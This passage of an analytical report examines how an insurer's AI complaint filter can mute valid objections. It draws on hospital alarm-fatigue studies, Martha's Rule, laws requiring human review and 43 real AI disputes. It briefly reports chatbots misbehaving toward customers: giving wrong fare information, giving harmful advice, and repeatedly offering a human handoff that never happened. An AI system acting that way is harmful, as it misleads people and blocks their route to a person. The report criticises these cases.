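Al Wahsh and colleagues showed the most overridden alerts to a panel of more than 30 clinicians and technical staff, and asked why each alert was needed, why people overrode it and whether it needed more work. Four of the eight most overridden alerts with stable trends existed mainly to satisfy regulations, so asking nurses to pay more attention would not have made those alerts more useful. The insurer could ask the same questions about the complaint types that reviewers dismiss most often.

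### Do false alarms slow people down?

When false alarms teach people to ignore real ones, researchers call it the "cry wolf" effect. Hospital observations are consistent with it. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) summarises a study by Bonafide and colleagues at a children's hospital, where fewer than 1% of alarms needed action and nurses took more than ten minutes on average to respond. *Reduction of Clinical Alarms in the Paediatric Intensive Care Unit* (van de Ruit, 2025) reports that Bonafide and colleagues also found that nurses responded more slowly after frequent alarms that needed no action.

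The Swedish data suggest that the effect depends heavily on how serious an alarm appears. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a severe alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a less severe one. Confirming a severe alarm took one second longer for every 128 extra alarms an hour, while confirming a less severe one took one second longer for every 4.8. If alarms in one of the larger departments doubled from 120 to 240 an hour, staff would therefore take about one second longer to confirm severe alarms and 25 seconds longer to confirm less severe ones.

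This is an association, so the extra alarms may not have caused the delays. Busy hours have more alarms and leave staff less time to respond. Johansson and colleagues didn't know which alarms were false, and someone can confirm an alarm without examining the patient properly. But the pattern fits their interviews. One nurse compared the alarms to the boy who cried wolf, while some other staff thought they still reacted quickly to the most severe ones.

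A complaints team probably also saves its attention for complaints that look serious. That would protect a customer who reports chest pain, but not one who writes only "I was NOT late".

Making each alarm easier to check may help even if the number of alarms stays the same. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* describes a controlled test of a smartwatch that helped nurses decide which alarms to deal with first. With the watch, their median response time fell from 8.12 to 3.27 minutes for alarms that needed action and from 3.62 to 1.58 minutes for those that didn't. The test supports giving reviewers better tools, but it didn't vary the share of false alarms, so it doesn't measure the cry-wolf effect.

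### Why people miss rare targets

In laboratory experiments, researchers can change how often a target appears while keeping the task the same. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes the best-known result, by Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect and have also found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

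The cause of the effect is less clear. People may stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that habit can also contribute, because people who nearly always press "absent" begin to press it too quickly. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches by 60 volunteers when targets appeared in 10% and in 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

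The explanation matters because many plausible remedies have failed, including several listed by Becker and colleagues. Neither forcing people to wait before they answered nor splitting each display into two smaller ones eliminated the effect. Using eye trackers to show people which areas they hadn't looked at made no difference. Filming people improved detection in general, but they still missed more targets when targets were rare. Having two people search reduced the effect in one study but not in another.

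*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies and only one increased detection. The successful remedy was to give people short bursts of searches with many targets and tell them whether they had answered correctly, but this also made them report more targets that weren't there.

Becker and colleagues tried a similar remedy without the bursts. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among L-like shapes, and a T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary searches. In some sessions, the researchers scattered 50 extra searches among these, each with a known target, and showed students where the target was after they answered. Students then found more of the targets in the ordinary searches. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, unlike in the earlier work.

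In the second experiment, students had to look for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were of one kind, students got better at finding that kind but not the other. When the planted targets included both kinds, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared.

A third experiment tracked the eyes of 32 students and planted one kind of target four times as often as the other. Overall, students found 75.6% of the targets in ordinary searches, compared with 68.0% without planted targets. They looked first at shapes resembling the more frequently planted target, but didn't examine noticeably more of each display. A fourth experiment suggested that planted targets help mainly by making targets seem more common, and not through feedback alone.

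These experiments apply only partly to complaints. The share of valid alerts in the insurer's queue, 7.5%, is close to the 10% that Becker and colleagues used. A complaint also stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, as an X-ray does in breast screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate in breast screening at three or four cancers per 1,000 women. But finding a T takes a few seconds and no judgement, while deciding whether a customer is right may require a claim file and a phone call. Reviewers may well give up too early when they expect a complaint to be invalid, but the laboratory figures don't show how often.

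### Hospital programmes that cut alarms

Some hospitals have greatly reduced their alarms and found no sign of harm. Philips' *Time series evaluation of improvement interventions to reduce alarm notifications* (2026) summarises a 3.5-year programme in a children's heart unit, which Pater, Sosa and colleagues described in *BMJ Quality & Safety* in 2020. Initial alarm notifications fell by 68%, from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day. The share of nurses who agreed that they could respond quickly and appropriately rose from 32% to 76%.

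Raising thresholds was only one part of the programme. Staff also maintained the electrodes better, adjusted alarm limits and delays, switched off default alarms that needed no action, and changed which alarms went to whom. They silenced the alarms in patients' rooms but kept sending notifications to nurses. Emergency team calls and transfers to intensive care didn't change. Because the study compared results before and after many simultaneous changes, it can't show which of them worked. Philips also has a commercial interest in the results because it sells alarm systems.

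A randomised trial had a less impressive result. Bonafide, Localio and colleagues (2018), in *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, assigned four of eight wards at a children's hospital to discuss the patients with the most alarms at a daily meeting. Alarms on those wards fell by only two per patient per day compared with the other wards, a difference that could easily be chance. Patients discussed at the meetings had 97 fewer alarms a day than similar patients who were not discussed, but the wards discussed fewer than one patient a day on average, too few to affect the total.

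The trial also shows why a control group is important. Alarms fell by 135 a day for the patients discussed at the meetings, but they also fell by 38 for the other patients, probably in part because patients with unusually many alarms one day tend to have fewer the next. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole drop of 135 to the meetings. An insurer that reforms its worst complaint category after a bad month could make the same mistake.

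*Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues, 2018) studied software that suggests new settings when nurses repeatedly silence the same alarm. Less urgent heart-rate alarms fell by 9.3% and breathing-rate alarms by 11.8%, but medium- and high-priority alarms together fell by only 2.8%. Fewer nurses reported that someone had ignored an important alarm. The study had no control group, and researchers from Philips, which makes the software, took part.

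Teaching nurses to manage alarms better doesn't guarantee good responses either. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* studied a manual for intensive care nurses and found that effective responses, in which a nurse checked the alarm and then dealt with its cause or told a doctor, rose only from 38.9% to 46.9%. Nurses still silenced, ignored or delayed dealing with more than half of the alarms. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 publications and found little direct evidence about whether such programmes improve patient monitoring or last.

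### Why harm is harder to detect in complaints

A hospital can check whether a quieter alarm system harms patients because it keeps other records of their health. In the trial by Bonafide and colleagues, researchers reviewed every emergency call for a patient whose alarms the staff had discussed. They found 26 calls and no cardiac or respiratory arrests, and judged that none of the calls resulted from the alarm changes. Ruppel and colleagues reviewed deaths and resuscitations and found none related to alarms.

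A stable number of emergency calls isn't entirely reassuring, because staff may call the emergency team less often if they fail to notice that a patient is getting worse. Measurements that continue while the alarm is silent are more reliable. *Optimisation of clinical workflow and monitor settings safely reduces alarms* (2020) found that newborns spent more time at a safe oxygen level after a programme to reduce alarms. McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues (2021) used a similar measure in *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, which aimed to halve brief oxygen alarms.

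Even a good check can miss rare harm. Bonafide and colleagues recorded 580 discussions with no related emergency. If the discussions were independent, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no emergencies at a true rate of one in about 190.

The insurer has no equivalent of the oxygen reading. If a nurse misses an alarm, other staff may notice and record that the patient is getting worse, but if a reviewer dismisses a valid complaint, the customer loses $200 and the claim stays marked as correctly refused. An ombudsman may overturn a few refusals, but only for people who persist, and often months afterwards. The insurer could create an independent record by rechecking a random sample of refused claims, including those nobody complained about. Until it does, "no increase in upheld complaints" is poor evidence that a quieter queue is safe, because dismissing more valid complaints would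 also keep that number down.

Many oxygen alarms stop within seconds because the reading has returned to normal, so a short delay can filter them out at little risk. But a customer who stops complaining may have given up, so a rule that ignored complaints unless the customer wrote twice would select for persistent customers rather than valid complaints.

### When fewer alerts help valid objections

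Suppose the insurer's reviewers recognise 70% of the valid objections they open. This figure is invented, but we can use it to compare three of the thresholds considered earlier.

| Alerts a month | Valid alerts | Share reviewers must recognise to uphold 105 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 150 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 120 | 87.5% |
| 280 | 80 | Impossible |

Cutting the queue from 2,000 to 1,000 alerts helps valid objections only if reviewers become much better at recognising them. The laboratory results give little reason to expect that from this change alone, because the share of valid alerts would rise from 7.5% to just 12%. Cutting the queue to 280 would do harm even if reviewers recognised every valid objection left in it.

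A higher threshold is more useful when staff can't read the whole queue. If the insurer has time for only 1,000 reviews and picks them at random from 2,000 alerts, reviewers will open about 75 valid objections. With the higher threshold, they will open 120. But they could open the same 120 by starting with the highest scores and leaving the other 1,000 alerts in the queue. This is better than closing those alerts automatically, because managers can see how many people are still waiting.

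The best way to reduce alerts is to remove false alarms without removing valid objections. Hospitals can prevent some false alarms with better electrode care, and the insurer could prevent some in deadline disputes by asking for the appointment date. If this removed 1,000 false alarms and no valid objections, half the alerts would remain and 15% of them would be valid. Reviewers could then spend ten minutes on each alert instead of five, without the insurer hiring anyone.

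However, separating useless alerts from useful ones can be difficult. Van de Ruit trained models to identify alarms that needed action, using data from 26 children in intensive care, and the best model did no better than guessing. Nurses also said that alarms that needed no action could still be early warnings. Similarly, a complaint that a reviewer can't uphold may be the first sign of a fault that later complaints confirm.

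### Choices for a complaint queue

First, the insurer could make a proper review easy by showing the customer's message next to the receipt and the date the AI system read from it. A reviewer could then see "04/03" and "4 March" together without searching the claim file. This is the same idea as the nurses' smartwatch, but the insurer would have to test whether it helps here.

Batch size probably matters too, but the evidence is indirect. If wandering attention causes many of the misses, shorter batches with breaks between them should help. But splitting a visual search into smaller parts didn't remove the low-prevalence effect, so smaller batches may not be enough. The insurer could start with batches of 25 alerts, about two hours' work at five minutes each, and compare error rates at the beginning and end of each batch.

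The mix of complaints in a batch also matters. A reviewer who reads 100 deadline disputes in a row may well see no valid ones and conclude that they are all groundless. A surge makes this more likely. If precision falls to 1.6%, as in the earlier example, someone who reads 100 alerts a day will see no valid objections on about one day in five. Mixing complaint types would make valid objections less rare in each batch, but reviewers may work more slowly when they have to keep switching between subjects.

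Rotating reviewers could prevent one person from spending months on a category of complaints that are almost always invalid, but it could also leave nobody responsible. Most staff in the Swedish emergency departments thought the whole team shared responsibility for alarms, and one doctor said that people sometimes left them for somebody else. If the insurer rotates reviewers, it should give each complaint one named owner. It should also keep experts available, because a new reviewer may not know that American receipts put the month first.

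Closure targets push reviewers towards quick dismissals. A reviewer who has to close 20 complaints an hour has three minutes for each, so if a proper check takes five, they can meet the target only by skipping some checks. Laboratory evidence suggests that rewards can affect detection. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that people detected rare search targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* also found, as its title indicates, that intrinsic motivation helps people detect rare targets.

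The insurer should therefore judge reviewers on whether their decisions were right, by having a second person check a sample. Rewarding them only for upheld complaints would create the opposite problem, since they could earn more by upholding invalid ones. The same paper's title also credits false feedback, but misleading staff about their own performance is a bad idea because they might stop believing accurate feedback too.

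Planting known valid cases has the most direct experimental support. Airport scanners in many countries do something similar by adding images of weapons to the scans of passengers' bags and telling the screener afterwards. According to Becker and colleagues, airports have mainly used this for training and to monitor performance, but it may also help screeners find real threats. Planted cases can also measure recall, though that separate use has its own problems.

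The insurer would need about 467 planted cases a month to raise the share of valid cases in its queue from 7.5% to 25%. Reviewing them would take 39 hours, nearly a quarter of one reviewer's time. If the planted cases raised detection by about 7.6 percentage points, as in the eye-tracking experiment, reviewers would recognise roughly 11 more of the 150 valid objections. If the insurer spent those 39 hours on alerts just below its present threshold instead, reviewers would open only four or five more valid objections. Planted cases could therefore be worth the time, but the 7.6-point figure comes from an experiment in which students looked for letters.

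The insurer should also plant cases with several kinds of past fault and change the kinds regularly. If the planted cases all concern wrongly calculated payments, reviewers may get better at finding those but no better at noticing misread dates. No set of planted cases can include a fault that nobody has discovered, but the earlier experiments by Wolfe's group found some benefit even when the planted guns and knives differed from the real targets. The insurer must remove planted cases from the records it uses to retrain the filter, or the filter will overestimate how common valid objections are.

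The main alternative to planting known cases is a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases was no better than having two people screen the images. For the insurer, a second reading of every alert would raise the monthly review time from 167 to 334 hours. The insurer would do better to reserve second readings for dismissed complaints about serious harm, and to hide the first reviewer's decision from the second until both have looked at the claim file.

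## Giving objections a separate route to a person

Even a well-tuned pipeline will wrongly close some valid objections, and people who complain again usually go back through the same filters. If the travel insurer's customer replies to the letter about the 30-day rule, the classifier will probably label the reply "disputes deadline" too. One remedy is a separate route, where the ordinary filters can't close an objection and someone outside the team running the AI system answers it.

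At the insurer, it could work like this:

1. Every refusal and every automatic closing letter tells the customer how to ask for a review by a person. A one-word reply is enough.
2. No score, abuse filter or exclusion can reject the request. Software may put urgent cases first and merge exact copies, but it can't close a case.
3. A reviewer outside the claims team opens the claim file and the original receipt, and can pay the claim without the claims team's permission.
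4. The customer gets a decision by a fixed date, with a reason that deals with the evidence they gave.
5. If the reviewer finds a fault in the AI system, the system's owner has to answer in writing and look for other claims with the same fault.

The customer with the American receipt would get a review without knowing anything about date formats. The ordinary filter selects messages by their content, while this route relies on the sender's decision to ask for a review, so it is most useful if people who are right ask more often than people who are wrong.

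### Martha's Rule in English hospitals

The best-measured example of such a route is Martha's Rule, a hospital policy unrelated to AI that the health service in England began to introduce in 2024. It is named after Martha Mills, who died in 2021, aged 13, after developing sepsis in hospital. Staff didn't respond to her family's concerns that she was getting worse, and a coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if she had been moved to intensive care earlier. Her parents then campaigned for the rule.

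Under Martha's Rule, staff ask patients and families about the patient's condition at least once a day, according to NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months*. Patients and families can call for an urgent review if they think nobody is responding to a deterioration, and staff with the same worry can ask a different team to look at the patient.

The helplines received 12,301 calls between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 4,047 helped identify acute deterioration, and 2,310 patients then had their treatment changed. These changes included 524 potentially life-saving transfers to a higher level of care. NHS England reports separate figures for calls from staff, so subtracting them gives the figures for all other callers.

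| Caller | Calls | Helped identify acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,781 | 1,080 | 61% |
| Patients and families | 10,520 | 2,967 | 28% |
| All | 12,301 | 4,047 | 33% |

If a manager had tried to reduce false alarms by accepting calls only from groups that were right more than half the time, only staff would have qualified. Calls would have fallen by 86% and precision would have risen from 33% to 61%, but the helplines would have lost 2,967 (73%) of the 4,047 calls that identified a deterioration. By the rule used earlier for thresholds, ignoring patients and families would make sense only if missing a deteriorating patient were less bad than about two and a half needless reviews.

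Many of the other calls were also warranted. Of these, 2,951 led staff to address clinical concerns such as delayed medication or tests, and another 3,054 helped resolve problems with communication or discharge. Together with the calls involving deterioration, they make up 82% of all calls.

The staff who called had clinical training and worked in the hospital, but they still needed a separate route to get some patients reviewed. Martha's parents see this as evidence that hierarchy and some doctors' resistance to being challenged affect care every day. An insurance clerk who notices the date fault could have the same difficulty with the claims manager, so the insurer should open its route to employees as well.

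Precision may have fallen as more people used the helplines. NHS England's *Over 10,000 calls to Martha’s Rule in first 16 months* counted 10,119 calls up to December 2025, 34% of which identified a deterioration. Subtracting those from the later totals leaves 2,182 calls for January and February 2026, 27% of which identified one. But the average number of deteriorations identified each month rose from about 216 to 295. Two months is a short period, and corrections to earlier records could account for some of the change. Still, a manager who tracked only precision would have thought the scheme was getting worse.

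### What the hospital figures leave open

These totals have no control group. Ward staff would have noticed some of the deteriorations anyway, perhaps an hour later, so the figures don't show how many patients the scheme saved. The health service also classifies the results of its own scheme, and phrases such as "helped identify" and "potentially life-saving" can be interpreted generously. Comparing hospitals that started early with similar ones that started late would give much stronger evidence.

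The figures also cover only people who called. An interim evaluation summarised by NHS England included a September 2025 survey of 2,047 people. Only 32% had heard of Martha's Rule, most of them through the news. People with a higher education were four times more likely to know about it, and awareness was 40% higher in upper income groups. At three early hospital sites, the evaluation found barriers for several groups, including isolated people, older adults, and people with cognitive impairments, poor literacy or trouble with the language.

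Patients from the most deprived group accounted for 26.1% of the calls that identified a deterioration, compared with 14.5% for the least deprived. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show equal access, because more deprived patients may also make up a larger share of those who deteriorate.

The 33% figure won't carry over to complaints about AI. A clinician can examine a patient and often settle the question quickly, and ignoring a deterioration doesn't save a hospital money the way refusing a valid claim saves the insurer money. The arithmetic still applies. A large group whose objections are usually wrong can supply most of the valid ones, and a filter that scores people by their group's record will discard those valid objections.

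### Who should review the objection

Like the person who approves exclusions, the reviewer shouldn't report to the claims team. The reviewer could report to the head of compliance instead, and have a budget that the claims team can't cut.

Giving the reviewer a separate manager doesn't help if the reviewer sees only the information the AI system was given. Someone who reads "date of treatment: 4 March" on a summary screen will agree with the refusal, however independent they are, so they need to see the receipt itself.

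*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) makes a broader case for this kind of review. It argues that accuracy isn't enough for people to accept the authority of AI systems, because they also want reasons they can follow and a credible second look. It recommends impartial review with published timelines, access for reviewers, and remedies that correct both the individual outcome and the rule behind it.

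Abiri also doubts that a company can supply all of this alone. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions about posts on the company's platforms, can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it can't justify Meta's power to make them. Similarly, the insurer's reviewer can correct a misread date but probably can't rule that the insurer should stop letting AI refuse claims. A customer with that objection needs a regulator, a court or an ombudsman, so the reviewer's letter should explain how to reach one.

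### Rights in European law

European law requires parts of this design, but no single rule covers all of it.

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to a full complaints route. Online platforms, except small ones, must let users challenge decisions such as the removal of a post or the suspension of an account. Complaining is free, and users have at least six months to do it. The platform must give a reasoned decision under the supervision of qualified staff, and can't decide the complaint solely by automated means. This has applied to platforms in general since February 2024. But the article doesn't require the staff to be independent of the team that made the original decision, and it doesn't cover insurance claims.

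Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, is more relevant to the insurer. It restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that software makes without human involvement. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, for example, but the company must then let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the result. The insurer might argue that refusing a $200 claim isn't significant enough to be covered. It might also have a clerk approve each refusal to avoid the article, though European data protection regulators have said token human involvement isn't enough.

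The EU's AI Act adds two weaker rights. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think somebody has broken the act can complain to the national authority that supervises it. The authority takes complaints into account in its supervision, but doesn't have to give the person a new decision. Article 86 entitles people to a clear explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems. That could help someone write a better objection, but nobody has to review it. The act lists pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance as high-risk uses, but not travel claims, so the customer with the American receipt would probably get nothing from Article 86.

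Both articles apply from 2 August 2026 under the AI Act as adopted in 2024. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses on that list. The proposal didn't change the date of Article 86, but the right it grants depends on a system being classified as high-risk, so it's worth checking the act's current text before relying on that right.

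### Rights in American law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines a real review unusually well. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision and consider the primary evidence available, so a clerk who approves every refusal without opening the receipt would not qualify. The reviewer must also understand the main factors behind the system's output and "not default to" it.

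The law covers insurance claim decisions, among others. If software materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the software's role in plain language and tell the person about their rights. The person can then request a human review and ask the company to correct inaccurate personal data, which would presumably include a misread treatment date. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

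The law also has large gaps. A company has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and it chooses the reviewer, who could work for the claims manager. The state attorney general enforces the law, and people can't sue under it. The law also excludes routine steps such as "customer service triage" if they don't materially influence whether someone gets a service. It would therefore cover the insurer's refusal, but perhaps not the filter that suppressed the customer's objection.

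California's AB 1609 requires large businesses to make a good-faith effort to connect customers with a human within 15 minutes of a request, or to schedule an appointment, according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills*, a summary from the governor's office carried by newsroomamerica.com (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 for businesses with more than $500 million in revenue, with fines of up to $5,000 per violation, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee defines a customer service agent broadly enough to include contractors, so a customer might reach a contractor within 15 minutes who only repeats the 30-day rule.

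The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announces a law that stops employers in the state from relying only on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone. The law puts a person into the process before the decision, so the worker doesn't have to find a complaints channel to reach one.

New York City proposed its own rule in October 2026. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that companies would have to tell customers when they are dealing with an automated system and let them choose to talk to a person. Companies would also have to stop sending people repeatedly to menus that don't answer their questions. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* notes that the proposal covers old-fashioned phone menus as well as chatbots. *Your Bot Answered.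 Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the city would presume a company with no route to a person was breaking the rule, unless the company could show otherwise. If no one was free, the company could offer an alternative such as a callback or an email address, though emails could end up going through the same automated filter.

### How institutions responded in 43 disputes

Laws and policies describe what should happen when people object to an AI system. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines what did happen in 43 real disputes, which the researchers chose from an incident database, earlier studies and news reports. In every case, identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable institution. The researchers coded each institution's responses, and a case could have several.

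| Response | Cases |
|---|---|
| Defended the algorithm as the right choice | 20 |
| Avoided scrutiny, for example by claiming trade secrecy | 16 |
| Denied responsibility | 15 |
| Denied or played down the harm | 15 |
| Restricted who could complain, when or where | 9 |
| Made small concessions or delayed | 6 |

When a customer complained that Air Canada's chatbot had given wrong information about a fare, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. When a user reported harmful advice from a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, no filter blocked the report, but a vice-president of the charity who read it accused the user of making it up. The charity acknowledged the problem only after other evidence confirmed it.

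An official complaints route can become an obstacle. In Arkansas, an algorithm sharply cut home-care hours for nearly half of the people it assessed. When some of them sued, the state agency argued that they first had to exhaust its administrative procedures, but the state's Supreme Court disagreed. The insurer should therefore never require people to use its separate route before going to an ombudsman or a court.

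Institutions abandoned the system or practice in 16 cases and made wider policy or institutional changes in 15, with some overlap. People received compensation or had their position restored in at most seven cases, one of which is doubtful because the researchers' summary says it is still in court. Six cases ended with a symbolic response or none. The researchers recorded no remedy for individuals in 12 of the 16 cases where the system or practice was abandoned, although a few of those, such as a protest against a military contract, involved no obvious person to compensate.

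A formal win could also take years to change anything. People in Idaho challenged a formula that set their Medicaid budgets, and in 2017 the state agreed to replace it. A court found the state in contempt in March 2025 because it still hadn't complied, and the work remained unfinished in 2026. By contrast, 13 of the 43 disputes ended in the year they began. Pi and colleagues found that quick results were more likely when the harm was clear, someone was plainly responsible and the institution had a cheap alternative.

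The insurer's date fault has all three features, so a complaint about it ought to be easy to resolve once someone understands it. But these 43 disputes attracted publicity, lawyers or regulators, and Pi and colleagues acknowledge that quieter cases are missing. The counts show how institutions resist objections, but not how often. A customer owed $200, with no journalist helping them, may well do worse.

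### What the route would cost

Businesses object to the cost of providing human contact. In its letter *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, warning of significant compliance costs, higher prices and possibly worse service. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised an earlier version as too rigid. That version allowed only five minutes to connect a customer to a person. The final law allows 15 minutes and the option of an appointment, which meets part of that objection.

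A review route doesn't need staff on call, so the insurer can estimate its cost from the number of requests. The ordinary filter mutes 98,000 reports a month, 50 of them valid. Suppose 40% of the people with valid objections and 1% of the others ask for a review. The insurer then gets about 1,000 requests a month, 20 of them valid. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes 167 hours, which would require one more full-time reviewer.

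If ten minutes of review costs $6, the route costs $6,000 a month and recovers $4,000 for customers, assuming the reviewer recognises every valid objection. On those figures alone, it costs $2,000 a month more than it recovers. But if a review exposes a new fault that has cost 20 other customers $200 each, it recovers another $4,000. One such discovery every two months would cover the difference.

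Lowering the filter's threshold would take about as much work per valid objection as the separate route. Going from 2,000 to 5,170 alerts would catch 30 more valid objections at nearly nine hours each, compared with a little over eight for the separate route. But the separate route also finds objections that the filter scores very low, such as an angry eleven-word message, which even a much lower threshold might miss.

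The result depends heavily on the 40% figure, which is invented. If people with valid objections were no more likely to ask than anyone else, the reviewer would still get about 980 requests but would find a valid one only every two months. The insurer should try the route for a few months on one type of claim before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

### Misuse

People may also use the route for hopeless or dishonest claims, and it could attract the AI-written complaints that already strain ordinary channels. Martha's mother, Merope Mills, says the hospital scheme is "not being overused". She campaigned for it, so she isn't neutral, but the figures support her claim. Even in January and February 2026, the helplines received about 1,100 calls a month. If the 143 pilot sites had taken all of them, each would have averaged fewer than two a week.

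The insurer should expect more misuse than a hospital. Few people want an urgent medical review that they don't need, but anybody might send a one-word reply for a chance at $200. The insurer could allow one review per decision, and another only if the customer has new evidence. That would stop endless repeats without making people prove their case before anyone looks at it. If the queue still grew too long, the insurer could tell people how long the wait was and hire more reviewers. It shouldn't let the ordinary filter choose which requests to answer, because the separate route is meant to bypass that filter.

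### A route that exists only on paper

Some routes to a person do not work. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) describes a PayPal customer who had lost $125 to hackers and asked a chatbot for help. The chatbot offered to connect the customer to a human, the customer typed "Yes", and the chatbot made the same offer again, four times in all. China's consumer association has recorded a notable increase in complaints about AI customer service, including difficulty reaching a person. *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (China Daily, 2026) describes a woman whose smart lock had failed, leaving her family and a six-month-old baby outside. She could reach only a robot on the company's hotline and eventually paid for a locksmith herself.

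Ordinary performance figures can make such failures look like successes. Brinsa describes "containment", the share of conversations that never reach an employee. A customer who gives up raises this figure just as much as one who gets an answer. If the insurer rewarded managers for high containment, they would have a reason to hide the review route in small print.

The insurer can test the route by sending complaints through it from ordinary customer accounts, each about a refusal it knows was wrong. If it sends 29 and all of them reach a person and get the right decision, it can be 95% confident that at least 90% of similar complaints would too. It should send some in poor English and some by phone, since the hospital evaluation found that language and literacy can keep people out.

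The reasons in decision letters can also show whether anyone looked at the customer's evidence. "Your claim was late under the 30-day rule" could go to anybody, while "You told us that you saw the doctor on 3 April, but the clinic has confirmed 3 March" shows that someone checked. A person outside the review team could read 50 letters a month and count how many address the customer's evidence. Customers whose claims succeed should get an explanation too. The evaluation of Martha's Rule found that hospitals needed to tell patients more clearly what they had done after a call.

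The best sign that the route works is a change in the AI system. The insurer should list every fault that reviewers report, with the owner's answer, the date of the repair and the number of other claims corrected. For the date fault, the claims team would search for every refused claim with an American receipt from the first twelve days of a month. Air Canada did something similar on a small scale when it updated its chatbot after a tribunal ordered it to compensate the customer. If the insurer's reviewers instead pay a few customers every month for the same misread dates, the route helps only people who know how to ask.

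## Measuring what the pipeline has muted

A separate route recovers only the objections of people who use it. Estimating how many valid objections the pipeline mutes in total requires searching the muted reports. The simplest method is a discard audit, in which reviewers check a random sample of those reports against the claim files.

Suppose the insurer uses the strict threshold from the earlier comparison. Each month it catches 80 valid objections and mutes 99,720 reports, 120 of them valid, for a recall of 40%. The insurer knows how many reports it muted, but not that 120 were valid. If reviewers check 300 muted reports, which takes 25 hours, they have about a 70% chance of finding no valid ones. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to check about 2,500, which takes 208 hours, compared with 23 hours to read all the alerts.

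### Why a clean audit proves little

If a random sample of *n* muted reports contains no valid ones, the insurer can be 95% confident that the share of valid reports among all the muted ones is no higher than about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because, if a share *p* of the muted reports is valid, the chance that the sample contains no valid ones is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*.

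| Muted reports read, none valid | Highest likely share valid | Valid objections muted | Lowest likely recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 997 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 299 | 21% |
| 2,500 | 0.12% | 120 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 | 73% |

A filter that lets through only 7% of valid objections could still produce the result "we checked 300 and found no mistakes", which would probably reassure a manager. To show that recall is at least 90%, the insurer would have to read about 28,000 muted reports without finding a valid one. It could spread the reading over many months, but it could combine the results only if neither the filter nor the claims system changed in that time.

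An audit that finds valid objections gives a rough estimate of how many were muted. If a sample of 2,500 muted reports includes three valid ones, the best estimate for all 99,720 muted reports is 3 ÷ 2,500 × 99,720, or about 120. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 25 to 350, so recall could be between 19% and 76%.

### Reading more reports near the threshold

The insurer can improve on a simple random sample because valid objections are not spread evenly among the muted reports. The loose threshold would raise 4,890 more alerts than the strict one, and 100 of those would be valid. So the band between the two thresholds contains 100 of the 120 muted valid objections but only 5% of the muted reports. If reviewers read 500 reports from this band and 500 from the rest, they will find about ten valid objections. A simple random sample of 1,000 would contain about one.

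The insurer then has to weight the results, because it read a much larger share of the band than of the rest:

Estimated valid objections muted = Σ *N* × (*x* ÷ *n*)

For each layer, *N* is the number of muted reports, *n* the number that reviewers read and *x* the number they found valid. If reviewers find ten valid reports among the 500 they read from the band and none among the 500 from the rest, the estimate is 4,890 × (10 ÷ 500) + 94,830 × (0 ÷ 500), or about 98. If the insurer applied the overall rate of ten in 1,000 to all the muted reports without weighting the layers, it would get almost 1,000.

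The estimate of 98 misses the 20 valid objections further down. Reviewers have about a 90% chance of finding none of those in a sample of 500. Finding one would add 190 to the estimate, raising it to 288. The insurer would get a more precise total by dividing its reading between the layers in proportion to *N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *N* is the number of reports in a layer and *p* is the share it expects to be valid. It would then read about 330 reports from the band and 670 from the rest.

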